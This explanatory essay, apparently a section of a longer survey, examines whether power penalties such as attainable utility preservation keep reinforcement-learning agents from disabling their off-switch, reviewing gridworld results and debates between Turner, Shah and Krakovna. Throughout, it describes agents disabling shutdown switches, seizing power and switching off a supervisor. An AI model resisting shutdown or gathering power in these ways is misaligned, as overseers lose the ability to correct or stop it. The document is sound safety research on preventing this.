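*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this gives the agent more to lose from shutdown. An agent that earns a single point for rescuing the vase has no task reward left to lose once it has finished. If it earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.996, it has up to 250 points to lose, and λ would have to be much larger to keep it from disabling its switch.

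### What should the agent do when it does nothing?

Many machines, unlike a vacuum cleaner, can't safely stand still. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. On a winding road, the car needs steering at every bend. Suppose it is worth 100 on the road and 0 after a crash. If it steers around a bend and the rollout ends on the straight stretch that follows, it is still worth 100. If it does nothing, it leaves the road and is worth 0. Steering therefore counts as a gain of 100 over doing nothing, the same as disabling an off-switch that the operators were certain to press. The symmetric and gains-only penalties both apply to steering, and they apply again at the next bend.

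A longer rollout can remove this penalty for steering, but it can also remove the penalty for escaping shutdown. The car does nothing after its first action, so if the rollout extends past the next bend, the car crashes whether or not it steers around this one. Both branches end at 0, so steering is not penalized. But the car also crashes if it disables its off-switch and then does nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, it ends up either crashed or switched off. Disabling the switch therefore produces no measured gain, even though the real car would go on driving.

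Lindner and colleagues use a jump to illustrate a related problem. The rollout includes the agent's jump but not the actions it would take to land safely. If the agent breaks in the imagined landing, the symmetric and losses-only penalties count a disaster that it would have avoided. The researchers suggest having the agent follow its current policy (its usual way of choosing actions) after the first action, while the baseline branch still uses inaction. This would let the agent land safely. But designers would have to keep the two branches different. If the agent followed its own policy in both, and that policy was to disable the switch at the next opportunity, it would be running at the end of both branches, and the comparison would have the same fault as the one-step version.

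Turner also proposes solving the driving problem with a better rollout policy. In the comments on Vika's post, he suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of the no-op. For the car, this might mean staying in its lane at a steady speed and leaving the off-switch alone. Ordinary steering would then incur almost no penalty, and disabling the switch would again count as a gain of 100. The substitute policy would have to accept shutdown, though. If it had learned to disable the switch, the baseline would be a car that keeps running, and escaping shutdown would incur no penalty.

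A designer could also write a safe policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of expert work and isn't always feasible. It also loses part of the appeal of power penalties, because designers have to specify good default behavior in advance for every situation that matters.

When Turner proposed an own-reward, gains-only penalty in 2020, he thought a randomly chosen action would work as well as the no-op for the baseline, unless that action systematically helped the agent achieve its goal. His reasoning applied to a one-step comparison and is harder to accept with rollouts. Suppose the vacuum has five possible actions, one of which disables the off-switch, and its operators are certain to switch it off otherwise. If the baseline is one random action followed by idleness, it has a 20% chance of disabling the switch. The baseline is then worth 20 instead of 0, so deliberately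 disabling the switch is a gain of only 80. Doing nothing becomes a loss of 20, so the symmetric and losses-only penalties now apply when the vacuum accepts shutdown.

If the robot acts randomly throughout a ten-step rollout and can disable the switch at any step, it has an 89% chance of doing so. The gain from deliberately disabling the switch therefore shrinks to about 11. A random action doesn't solve the car's problem either, because turning the wheel at random on a winding road is about as dangerous as letting go of it.

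Armstrong and Levinstein's work on low-impact AI, which predates these penalties, defined inaction as the designers never switching the agent on. This makes sense for measuring the agent's effects on the world. But an agent that is never switched on can't achieve anything, so its attainable utility is 0 from the start. A gains-only or symmetric penalty would then count everything a running agent can do as a gain, even if it stands still. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize standing still, but a capable agent can exploit this by building a helper that keeps working while the agent does nothing.

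## Which agents disable the off-switch in the survival gridworld?

Most of the experimental evidence on power penalties and shutdown comes from one small gridworld level. Turner and colleagues introduced it as Correction, and Krakovna and colleagues call it Survival. An agent shares a grid with a goal square and an off-switch. At each time step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, and it disables the switch by touching it. If the agent doesn't touch the switch within two time steps, it shuts down and the episode ends. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The episode also ends when the agent reaches the goal, or after 20 steps.

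The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. It can't get there before the shutdown, so it can earn the point only by disabling the switch. The designers also keep a score that the agent never sees, which counts the point for the goal but subtracts 2 for disabling the switch. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal scores −1 and standing still scores 0, so the best outcome by the hidden score is to leave the task unfinished.

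An agent that never did anything would also get this outcome. Turner and colleagues ran the same agents through four other levels, which helps rule out inaction as the explanation. In three, the agent should reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a human, or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. In the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.

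### Five of seven agents disabled the switch

For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 random auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a number between 0 and 1. One agent learned the attainable utilities for these functions by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. It moved at random for the first 4,000 and mostly followed its current best estimates for the rest. The discount factor γ was 0.996 and the penalty weight λ was 0.67.

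This agent is called model-free AUP (attainable utility preservation) because it doesn't need a model of the level. It compares each action with a single step of doing nothing. A standard agent learned its task in a similar way but had no penalty. The other five agents were planners, which had a perfect model of the level and could search nine steps ahead. Four of them used the attainable utilities that the model-free agent had learned. The fifth used relative reachability, with a λ of 0.2 to match Krakovna and colleagues' earlier experiments.

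| Agent | Penalty | Baseline | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | None | Disabled |
| Model-free AUP | Symmetric | Stepwise inaction, one step | Disabled |
| AUP | Symmetric | Stepwise inaction, with rollout | Left alone |
| Inaction AUP | Symmetric | Inaction, with rollout | Left alone |
| Starting state AUP | Symmetric | Starting state | Disabled |
| Decrease AUP | Losses-only | Stepwise inaction, with rollout | Disabled |
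| Relative reachability | Losses-only | Inaction, with rollout | Disabled |

The standard agent gains a point by disabling the switch and loses nothing. The model-free agent has a penalty, but its one-step comparison doesn't include the shutdown, so it receives almost no penalty for disabling the switch.

The AUP planner's nine-step rollout includes the shutdown, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain in power and the symmetric penalty discourages it. The inaction version also does not disable the switch, but it fails the vase level by putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

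Decrease AUP has the same baseline and rollout as full AUP and differs only in ignoring gains. Escaping shutdown doesn't lower any attainable utility, so this agent disables the switch. The relative reachability agent disables it for the same reason. These two results are the clearest experimental evidence that a losses-only penalty doesn't protect an off-switch.

Turner and colleagues say the starting-state agent fails for the same reason as the model-free one. Attainable utility at the start assumes that the agent will act optimally, which for most goals means disabling the switch and carrying on. Actually disabling the switch therefore changes attainable utility very little.

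Only the full AUP agent succeeded in all five levels. It finished its tasks in the other four with the same λ, so the penalty wasn't simply stopping it from acting when it left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents are significantly easier to correct. They add that, unlike some approaches that infer human preferences, the method doesn't require designers to have a correct model of what people might want.

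*Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that the level has only about 19 states. Turner counts this in the method's favor, because the agent leaves designers the option to shut it down, reprogram it and give it another job, even though nothing in so small a world could represent designers who want to do that. But the small size also makes the test easy. There is one switch, the shutdown is certain, and it comes well before the rollout ends.

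### Why the model-free agent stops only when λ exceeds 1

Turner and colleagues found that the model-free agent leaves its off-switch alone only when λ is above 1. A heavier penalty for disabling the switch doesn't seem to explain this, because with a one-step comparison that penalty is close to zero, and raising λ slightly above 1 barely increases it.

Reaching the goal reduces the agent's auxiliary values to zero, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. At a λ of 0.67, this is enough to make disabling the off-switch worthwhile. At 1.1, the agent would lose 0.1 points by reaching the goal, so it waits and shuts down.

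A designer can't rely on this to secure shutdown, because the same setting stops the agent from finishing any level with a goal square. It also depends on penalizing losses. A gains-only penalty doesn't apply to reaching the goal, which only lowers the agent's attainable utilities. A one-step gains-only agent would therefore keep the full point for reaching the goal and would still disable its switch when λ was slightly above 1. It would stop only if λ were so large that the penalty for the small gains from ordinary movement exceeded the goal's reward.

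### How the cost of finishing affects the planners

The penalty for reaching the goal may also have helped keep the full AUP agent from disabling its off-switch. The scale is the attainable utility after one step of doing nothing, which at the first step is close to the value of an agent that keeps running. If the planners used this scale, disabling the switch at the first step would count as a gain of about 1 after scaling and add a penalty of about λ. Reaching the goal would count as a loss of about 1 and add another λ.

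The table shows what an agent would receive for disabling the switch and then reaching the goal. It uses a rollout and λ = 0.67, and leaves out discounting and the small deductions for movement.

| Penalty | Cost of disabling the switch | Cost of reaching the goal | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Losses-only | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gains-only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

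An agent that does nothing gets 0. The symmetric agent should therefore leave the switch alone and the losses-only agent should disable it, which matches the experiments. The gains-only row is a prediction, because Turner and colleagues didn't test that agent. If the prediction is right, removing the penalty for losses, with everything else unchanged, would make the agent disable its switch.

A designer could probably fix this by raising λ. With a λ of 2, the gains-only agent would lose 2 points for disabling the switch, so it would leave the switch alone. It could still finish tasks in the other levels, because reaching a goal would remain unpenalized. A symmetric agent with a λ that high would give up on its tasks.

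These predictions depend on how the planners computed the scale. If they took it from the end of the idle rollout, the scale would be zero, because the idle agent is off by then. The formula would then need a different divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If that divisor were small, the penalty for disabling the switch would be far larger than 0.67, and a gains-only agent would not disable it at the default λ.

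### What Krakovna and colleagues found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the level separately, using agents that learned over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a hidden score, scaled so that 1 was the best behavior and 0 meant disabling the switch, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

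The experiment included relative reachability and attainable utility, each in a losses-only and a symmetric form. It also included an older measure, unreachability, which penalizes the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state.

| Measure and penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left alone | Left alone |
| Relative reachability, losses-only | Left alone | Disabled |
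| Relative reachability, symmetric | Left alone | Left alone |
| Attainable utility, losses-only | Left alone | Disabled |
| Attainable utility, symmetric | Left alone | Left alone |

The published table's caption is almost certainly a mistake. It describes the table as a summary of the Vase level, but the entries match the paper's discussion of the off-switch and differ from those in the actual Vase table.

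With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' results agree with those of Turner and colleagues. Agents disabled the off-switch under both losses-only penalties but under neither symmetric one. Turner and colleagues had predicted that relative reachability would pass all their levels if it used a symmetric penalty and a stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' results support part of that prediction, since making the penalty symmetric was enough to protect the off-switch even with the inaction baseline.

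The failures are more informative than the successes because the researchers chose each weight by looking for the behavior they wanted. An agent succeeded if at least one of the eight weights worked and failed only if none did. A heavier weight wouldn't help the losses-only penalty. Once the planned shutdown has passed, the inaction baseline is an agent that is off, and neither running nor finishing the task can leave the real agent with less power than that, so the penalty is zero at any weight.

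Unreachability probably succeeds because an agent that has disabled its switch can't easily get back to the state in which the switch turned it off. This is only weak support for using unreachability, which failed Krakovna and colleagues' box level with every baseline. There, it gives the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction, so the agent has no reason to avoid pushing it into a corner.

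Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline on the off-switch. When they compute rollouts, they assume that doing nothing in a given state always leads to the same next state, which isn't true in this level. The only evidence on the stepwise baseline therefore comes from Turner and colleagues.

### The disagreement about the starting state

The two papers report different results for agents that compare themselves with the starting state. Turner and colleagues' symmetric agent disabled the switch, but none of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did, including those penalized only for losses. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Once the switch is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state where the switch is present, so it has lost some power compared with the start.

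The penalty weight may matter more. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 and report that their starting-state agent also left the switch alone when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched over weights and could select a much heavier penalty whenever it improved the hidden score. The two sets of agents might therefore behave alike under equally heavy penalties, but the weights aren't directly comparable because the papers scale their penalties differently.

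It is less clear why a heavy weight should lead a starting-state agent to accept shutdown, since shutdown is itself a large loss compared with the start. Accepting it may reduce the agent's total penalty, because this baseline penalizes an irreversible change at every later step, and ending the episode after two steps stops those penalties early. The result would then depend on how each program handles the end of an episode, which has little to do with whether an agent respects its off-switch.

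Neither result makes the starting-state baseline a good choice, because it still encourages agents to interfere with events around them. Turner and colleagues' agent also blocked the pallet on its way to the human.

### When interruption traps the agent

Krakovna and colleagues mention that the difference between losses-only and symmetric penalties disappears in an older off-switch level. The level comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test levels for reinforcement learning agents. The agent has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and leaving it stuck there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent loses a point at every step, including while it is stuck, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. It can also take a longer route over a button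 that disables the interruption.

An agent that does nothing shuts down in the survival gridworld, but in the warehouse it stays at the start, where nothing interrupts it. The inaction baseline in the warehouse is therefore an agent that can still move. Pressing the button doesn't prevent anything that would have happened to the agent by default, so there is no large gain in power for the symmetric penalty to apply to.

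If the agent instead enters the corridor and gets stuck, it loses almost all its power compared with the baseline. The symmetric and losses-only penalties both penalize this loss at every remaining step, so under either one the agent has a reason to press the button first. This probably explains why the difference between the two penalties disappears.

A stepwise baseline with a rollout would probably have the same problem. An agent next to the button could wait nine steps and still press it afterwards, so pressing it now is hardly a gain. The symmetric penalty's success in the survival gridworld depends on the agent being shut down if it does nothing, so it doesn't extend to an interruption that the agent encounters only by doing its task.

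A gains-only penalty would not apply to getting stuck. But the agent would still get more task reward by pressing the button, because a stuck agent misses the 50 points and keeps losing a point per step.

Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in the warehouse without any power penalty. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruption, but only after the researchers changed its code slightly so that, when an interruption overrode its chosen move, it learned from the move that actually happened. An agent's response to interruption can therefore depend on how it learns as well as on its penalty.

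### What the experiments left out

Neither paper tested whether an agent would switch itself off. The survival gridworld has no action that does this, and its task reward is never negative, so the agent would have no reason to take such an action even if it could. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may seek shutdown when it expects a negative return from continuing. A test would need a level like theirs, where the agent loses a point with every step, with an added square that ends the episode.

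Neither paper tested whether an agent obeys a request to shut down. The yellow indicator only signals a shutdown that requires no action from the agent. To test obedience, researchers could keep the indicator but have the shutdown happen only if the agent steps onto a marked square.

Both papers also left out a gains-only penalty based on auxiliary reward functions, which would be the most direct comparison with the symmetric agents they tested. Testing Turner's later gains-only proposal wouldn't provide that comparison, because that proposal measures power by the agent's own task reward. The shutdown in the survival gridworld is also certain and only two steps away, so the results don't show how any of these agents would treat an unlikely or distant one.

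### Later work

No one appears to have published a rerun of the survival gridworld with a power penalty since these two papers. Turner reprinted the results in his 2022 dissertation without relative reachability, but the table still shows the starting-state agent disabling its off-switch.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the penalty in larger environments but didn't test shutdown. Its agents had to complete tasks in large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. A penalty based on a single random reward function reduced side effects with little loss in task performance. According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, this version used no model and no rollouts, so it relies on a one-step comparison, like the model-free agent that disabled its off-switch.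 Researchers haven't shown that the form of the penalty that protects an off-switch also works in larger environments.

*Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a code repository, adapts the method to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games. Its instructions are for CoinRun, one of those games, and it doesn't test the off-switch level.

Nayebi extended attainable utility preservation to a mathematical game in which an assistant chooses whether to disable its off-switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself off. The human and the assistant may each know things the other doesn't. The survival gridworld has no self-shutdown action. Nayebi's extension is a formal definition and doesn't replicate the gridworld experiment.

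More recent gridworld experiments on shutdown use other methods. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes. Their agents collect coins and can press buttons that make the game last longer. The researchers measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

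neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) · log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer game scores 0. Cullen and colleagues consider the training method promising for removing resistance to shutdown. It targets the preference for a longer life directly, whereas a power penalty leaves that preference in place and penalizes the agent for acting on it.

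*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies a learning agent, the "child", whose supervisor, the "mother", can interrupt its reward. The agent earns a separate care reward for responding to the supervisor's requests. In the training world, it does better by switching the supervisor off whenever the care reward is less than about 82% of what it earns for itself. To prevent this, the care reward would have to grow with the agent's own reward. Designers who use a power penalty have a similar problem when they choose λ.

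## Why drop the charge for losing power, and what happened when it was tried?

Every penalty that kept an agent from disabling its off-switch in the survival gridworld included a charge for losing power. In 2020 Turner proposed dropping that charge. He was considering an agent far more capable than the ones in the gridworlds, one that could instantly work out the best plan for any goal, and he expected it to find loopholes in the original penalty. Dropping the charge was the last of four changes he made to the formula.

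### Measuring power by the agent's own task

Turner started from the symmetric penalty with a single auxiliary reward function:

penalty = λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

He measured power using the survival reward, which gives 1 point for every step the agent is running. He considered it a good stand-in because an agent that gathers resources or takes over the world also becomes much better at staying on.

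But an agent usually gains power to do its task, and it may find a way to become much better at the task without becoming measurably better at surviving. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that watches the agent's behavior. Whenever the agent starts to pursue survival, the machine holds it to the level of survival it had before. The agent's attainable utility for survival never rises, so the penalty stays at zero however much power the agent gains for its task.

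Turner's fix was to measure power using the task reward R itself, which makes this an own-reward penalty. The machine no longer helps the agent avoid the penalty, because it would have to hold the agent back at the task the agent built it to advance.

Turner also considered the objection that the agent, which maximizes the penalized reward, might become much better at collecting that reward while its ability to collect the task reward R stays flat. He answered that a penalty can only subtract, so in every state the maximum penalized reward the agent can collect is no higher than the maximum task reward it can collect. Limiting its ability to collect R therefore also limits its ability to collect the penalized reward.

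This step relies on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that when an AI system's goals conflict with ours, the best plans for those goals tend to be catastrophic because they involve seizing power. If that is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Designers could then prevent catastrophes without telling the agent anything about human values, since they would only need to measure the agent's ability to achieve the goal they wrote down.

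### Immediate reward and a new scale

The own-reward penalty is flawed because Q includes the reward an action earns immediately, so a robot vacuum that enters the kitchen is penalized for earning the point its designers wanted it to earn. Turner therefore removed immediate reward from the penalty, which now compares only how much the agent could earn afterwards from the state it reaches by acting and from the state it reaches by doing nothing.

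Under this version, an agent can take any amount of reward in a single step, as long as its power doesn't change. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if short-sighted pursuit of the task reward is safe.

The next change was to the penalty's scale. Suppose the highest attainable utility is 1. Turner thought an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but would probably have to take power away from people to get from 0.9 to 0.99. The old scale divides each gain by the attainable utility after doing nothing. The first rise then counts as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the second as 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, so the more dangerous rise is penalized one eighth as much.

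Turner replaced this scale with the disadvantage of inaction, V(s) − Q(s, ∅), which is how much the agent expects to lose by doing nothing for one step. The best available action now has a penalty close to λ, however small the absolute gain. When the disadvantage is zero, doing nothing is optimal, so Turner has the agent do nothing.

He also hoped the new scale would help with shutdown. A one-step comparison shows almost no gain from preventing a shutdown that is still five minutes away. The new scale divides that gain by an equally tiny disadvantage, so the penalty no longer vanishes.

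### Two reasons to let losses go free

At this point the penalty was still symmetric. Turner gave two reasons for charging only for gains.

His first reason was that when power is measured by the agent's ability to earn its own task reward, R, that reward already discourages losses. A charge for losses makes sense with auxiliary reward functions, because the agent loses nothing by ruining its chances at goals it isn't pursuing. For example, a vacuum whose only reward is the kitchen point can lock the bedroom door without hurting its task.

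The second reason was that designers want the agent to be able to follow mild plans. A mild plan is usually worse for the task than the best plan, so following it often lowers the agent's attainable utility. A symmetric penalty would penalize the agent for that loss.

The robot vacuum example shows how much this matters. The vacuum again starts in the hallway, two steps from the kitchen, and γ is still 0.9. The table gives the penalty for three actions after each of Turner's changes, before multiplying by λ.

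| Version of the penalty | Roll toward the kitchen | Roll away from it | Enter it from the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward, symmetric | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Immediate reward left out | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Divided by the disadvantage of inaction | 1.11 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Only gains charged | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the penalty for rolling the wrong way is almost as large as the penalty for rolling the right way. Entering the kitchen carries a penalty of 10λ, because the robot uses up the only point it could ever earn, which looks like a total loss of power once immediate reward is left out. At any λ above about 0.09, the robot would never leave the hallway. Turner also mentions this benefit of the gains-only form, which no longer penalizes an agent for using up a one-off opportunity. After his two earlier changes, an agent with a one-off task could hardly work at all without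 the gains-only form.

The first reason holds only with the own-reward gauge. Even then, it fails when the task reward makes stopping attractive. For example, the vacuum that loses a point for every step the floor is dirty has a motive to give up its power.

### The final equation

With all four changes, the agent maximizes

penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

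Here s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a in state s, and s″ is the next state if it does nothing (∅). E averages over the possible next states. R, V, Q and λ keep their earlier meanings, with V and Q computed for the task reward.

In the hallway, V(s) is 0.9 and Q(s, ∅) is 0.81, so the disadvantage of inaction is 0.09. Rolling toward the kitchen takes the robot to the doorway, where its attainable utility is 1. Doing nothing leaves it in the hallway, at 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the penalized reward for rolling toward the kitchen is

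0 − 0.5 · (1 − 0.9) / 0.09 = −0.56

Entering the kitchen on the next step earns 1 point with no penalty, which is worth 0.9 after discounting for the delay. The trip is worth 0.9 − 0.56 = 0.34, so the robot goes. It would stay put if λ were above 0.81.

Turner says that the penalty for an action is generally at most λ. Here it is 1.11λ, because the formula doesn't discount the two future values in the numerator, but the excess shrinks as γ approaches 1. More generally, if neither the best action nor the no-op earns anything immediately, the penalty for the best action is λ/γ.

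Awkwardly, the vacuum therefore receives the same penalty for escaping a certain shutdown as for rolling one step toward the kitchen. Suppose the operators will switch it off after this step unless it disables the switch now. Disabling the switch leaves it in the hallway with an attainable utility of 0.9, and doing nothing leaves it with 0. Its current attainable utility is 0.81, since the kitchen is three actions away. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore λ · 0.9/0.81, or 1.11λ again.

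### The test in the survival gridworld

Turner reported one test of the final equation in the survival gridworld, which he called an empirical sanity check. The original symmetric, model-free agent disables its off-switch and finishes the level at any λ up to 1. With the final equation, the agent does so only at λ up to 0.125. He noted that the penalty now comes from following the optimal route beforehand, not from completing the level.

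Turner doesn't explain where 0.125 comes from, but it is the threshold one would expect if the agent takes eight penalized steps and then an unpenalized move onto the goal. Each penalty is about λ and the goal is worth 1 point, so the reward outweighs the penalties when 8λ < 1, or λ < 0.125. Exact discounting at γ = 0.996 lowers the threshold to 0.122. This explanation is an inference, since Turner doesn't give the length of the route.

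If the inference is right, the threshold depends on the number of penalized steps to the goal and has little to do with the off-switch. The agent would disable its switch at any λ up to about a third if the goal were three penalized steps away, but only up to about 0.05 if it were twenty steps away. In a level with no off-switch but an equally long route, it would refuse to finish at the same λ at which it leaves the switch alone here. No single λ would therefore let it complete the harmless level and accept shutdown in the other, unless the harmless route were shorter. The symmetric planning agent of Turner and colleagues managed both kinds of level at a single λ, because its rollout made the penalty for disabling the switch much larger than the penalty for an ordinary step.

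The comparison between 1 and 0.125 also can't isolate the effect of not penalizing losses, because Turner changed the gauge, the treatment of immediate reward and the scale at the same time. He didn't report results for the versions in between, but their thresholds follow from the formulas, assuming a route of nine moves, γ = 0.996, exact attainable utilities, and enough time for the agent to wait a step and still disable the switch.

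| Version of the penalty | Highest λ at which the agent would disable the switch |
|---|---|
| Own reward, symmetric | about 27 |
| Immediate reward left out | about 0.96 |
| Divided by the disadvantage of inaction | about 0.004 |
| Only gains charged | about 0.12 |

On these figures, the new scale lowers the threshold, and not penalizing losses raises it again by a factor of about thirty. The symmetric version accepts shutdown over a wider range of λ because it penalizes finishing the level so heavily, so the wider range is not a good reason to prefer it. But the test does not support the idea that a gains-only penalty makes an agent easier to switch off. To isolate the effect of ignoring losses, someone would have to run the original penalty with auxiliary reward functions and a rollout, and change only its treatment of losses.

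Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tried the own-reward gauge in their Game of Life levels, after a reviewer of their paper suggested it. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as much damage as an agent with no penalty. They explained that changes in the agent's ability to do its task didn't correlate with side effects. The result suggests that using the own-reward gauge loses the protection against side effects that made the original method attractive, though the experiment didn't test the final equation or shutdown.

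### Can an agent pursue a goal without becoming better able to achieve it?

Turner summed up his aim as an agent that optimizes its objective without becoming more able to optimize it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he didn't know what this meant. Optimizing for something over time means taking actions now that allow more of it later, which is also what it means to become more able to optimize for it. Only actions that earn reward immediately optimize the objective without increasing that ability. Shah could therefore interpret the instruction only as roughly "be short-sighted", which he thought would limit an AI system so much that it would be useless.

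The vacuum in the hallway illustrates his point. Rolling toward the kitchen brings no reward by itself and is useful only because it makes the kitchen easier to reach. The final equation penalizes that gain, but not entering the kitchen, which brings reward immediately.

Turner answered with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threatens to fire him if he expands production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead to prevent problems, as long as capacity ends up no higher than it started. Turner also contrasted three plans: making ten paperclips a day, making ten a day while also taking over the planet and holding the means to make millions, and taking over the planet and making millions. The first two plans make the same number of paperclips, but only the second of these involves a huge gain in power, so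 the distinction he wanted seemed natural to him.

Shah thought the example worked only because the owner had named the forbidden actions. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier with fewer defects. He couldn't tell which of these would count as expanding capacity. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions, said he still had the intuition that there was something to the idea, and put off a fuller answer.

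The factory example shows that people can draw such a line in familiar cases, but not that the equation draws it in the same place. The manager starts with a working factory and gets paid for using it, while the final equation penalizes the vacuum for every useful step until it arrives. Someone who later asked Turner about the equation made the same complaint about a paperclip robot. If all the robot can do in the next step is move its arm toward some wire, it is penalized for the movement and gets no reward yet. Designers could add small rewards for each useful movement, but then the robot would mostly do whatever a human had already judged helpful.

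Shah also argued that an agent able to predict everything that will happen never gains power as measured by its own forecast. It knows from the start how much reward it will collect, and carrying out its plan doesn't change that expectation. A penalty can detect a gain only by comparing the agent with a less capable version of itself, such as one that wastes a step. Auxiliary reward functions reduce this problem because the agent isn't following the best plan for those goals, so its ability to achieve them does change along the way. Shah thought that auxiliary functions gave a good, though not foolproof, measure of power, and that the own-reward version mostly lost this benefit. He said he would rather use either of two simpler methods than what remained: satisficing, in which an agent settles for a plan that is good enough, or quantilization, in which it picks at random from among the better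 plans.

### All or nothing

Krakovna also objected to the proposal, and said she was puzzled and disappointed that Turner had ended up proposing it. She suspected that an own-reward penalty directly opposes the task reward, so that, depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward, neither of which is useful.

For example, suppose an agent can expect 50 points if it does nothing for a step, 52 if it starts a modest plan, and 90 if it starts taking over the building. If we ignore discounting, immediate reward and later penalties, the disadvantage of inaction is 40, so the penalty is 0.05λ for the modest plan and λ for the takeover.

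Turner wanted the penalty for a catastrophic plan to be at least ten times the penalty for the most drastic plan that designers would still find reasonable. They could then start with a very large λ and lower it slowly until the agent did something helpful. In this example, the takeover's penalty is twenty times the modest plan's, but so is its benefit. Both plans therefore break even at λ = 40, and no value of λ makes the agent prefer the modest plan to both the takeover and doing nothing. At λ = 50 the agent does nothing. At λ = 20 the modest plan is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point and the takeover 40 − 20 = 20, so the agent takes over the building.

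The proportion isn't always this exact, because plans can differ in how many penalized steps they need and how much reward they earn right away. But the penalty still grows with the agent's reason for acting, which was Krakovna's worry. A penalty based on unrelated goals can at least be large for an action that does little for the task.

She also questioned measuring power by the agent's ability to earn the task reward. The penalty exists because that reward is not what people really want, so she saw little reason to expect this measure to protect anything people care about. Random auxiliary functions have a better chance of covering the outcomes that matter. Shah pointed out that the argument also needs limits on the AI's pursuit of its goal to leave humans able to pursue theirs. He agreed that they probably would if the penalty kept the AI's power low, but he doubted that it would do so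 unless it was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

Turner replied that he had never meant his proposal to preserve human values directly. He argued that an agent takes power for its own purposes, so if it has no reason to take power, people keep theirs. He agreed that the own-reward version would do badly in the Game of Life levels, but he didn't consider this a flaw, since those levels contain no one for the agent to take power from. He thought power-seeking might be the main danger from a superintelligent agent, and that smaller accidents could be dealt with later. Krakovna wasn't convinced of the conjecture behind this view.

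Krakovna had also said that nobody had validated the own-reward version experimentally. Turner called this incorrect and said it would be fair to say that nobody had validated it thoroughly. Krakovna answered that one shutdown gridworld was far from enough, and proposed a level with three possible outcomes: the agent just puts a strawberry on a plate, does so while also taking over the world, or does nothing. A convincing result would show the agent just putting the strawberry on the plate at some λ, instead of switching directly from taking over the world to doing nothing as λ rises. The survival gridworld can't show this because the agent has no mild way to reach the goal there.

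### What Turner kept

Turner conceded much of this in his replies to Krakovna. He said that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he wanted, though he thought the equations closed some loopholes and exposed the main difficulties in penalizing power. He remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward when the agent is superintelligent, but called that approach wildly inappropriate for problems like the Game of Life levels.

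He conceded more in his answer about the paperclip robot. He agreed that the final equation penalizes an agent for moving toward its objective, called this weird, and said it was one reason he was dissatisfied with the equation. He had wanted an agent that uses the resources it has but is heavily penalized for acquiring more. He compared it to a walker at 1,050 feet who may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet, and so can travel freely but not climb far. Turner was pessimistic about finding a simple formula for this.

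In the same answer he said he had come to think, over the previous year, that penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was worse than penalizing gains in its average attainable utility across many goals. So he stopped measuring power by the agent's own reward, but still described the penalty as one on gains. His first reason for not penalizing losses, that an agent won't throw away its ability to do its own task, doesn't apply to an average across goals it isn't pursuing. His second reason still applies, since a mild plan can lower that average.

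Turner's dissertation, two years later, returns to the earlier design, using auxiliary reward functions and the symmetric penalty in its main experiments. He proves that this penalty is roughly at least as large as the expected change, up or down, in the agent's average power. He uses this result to explain why the agent accepts shutdown in the survival gridworld. He says that he offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

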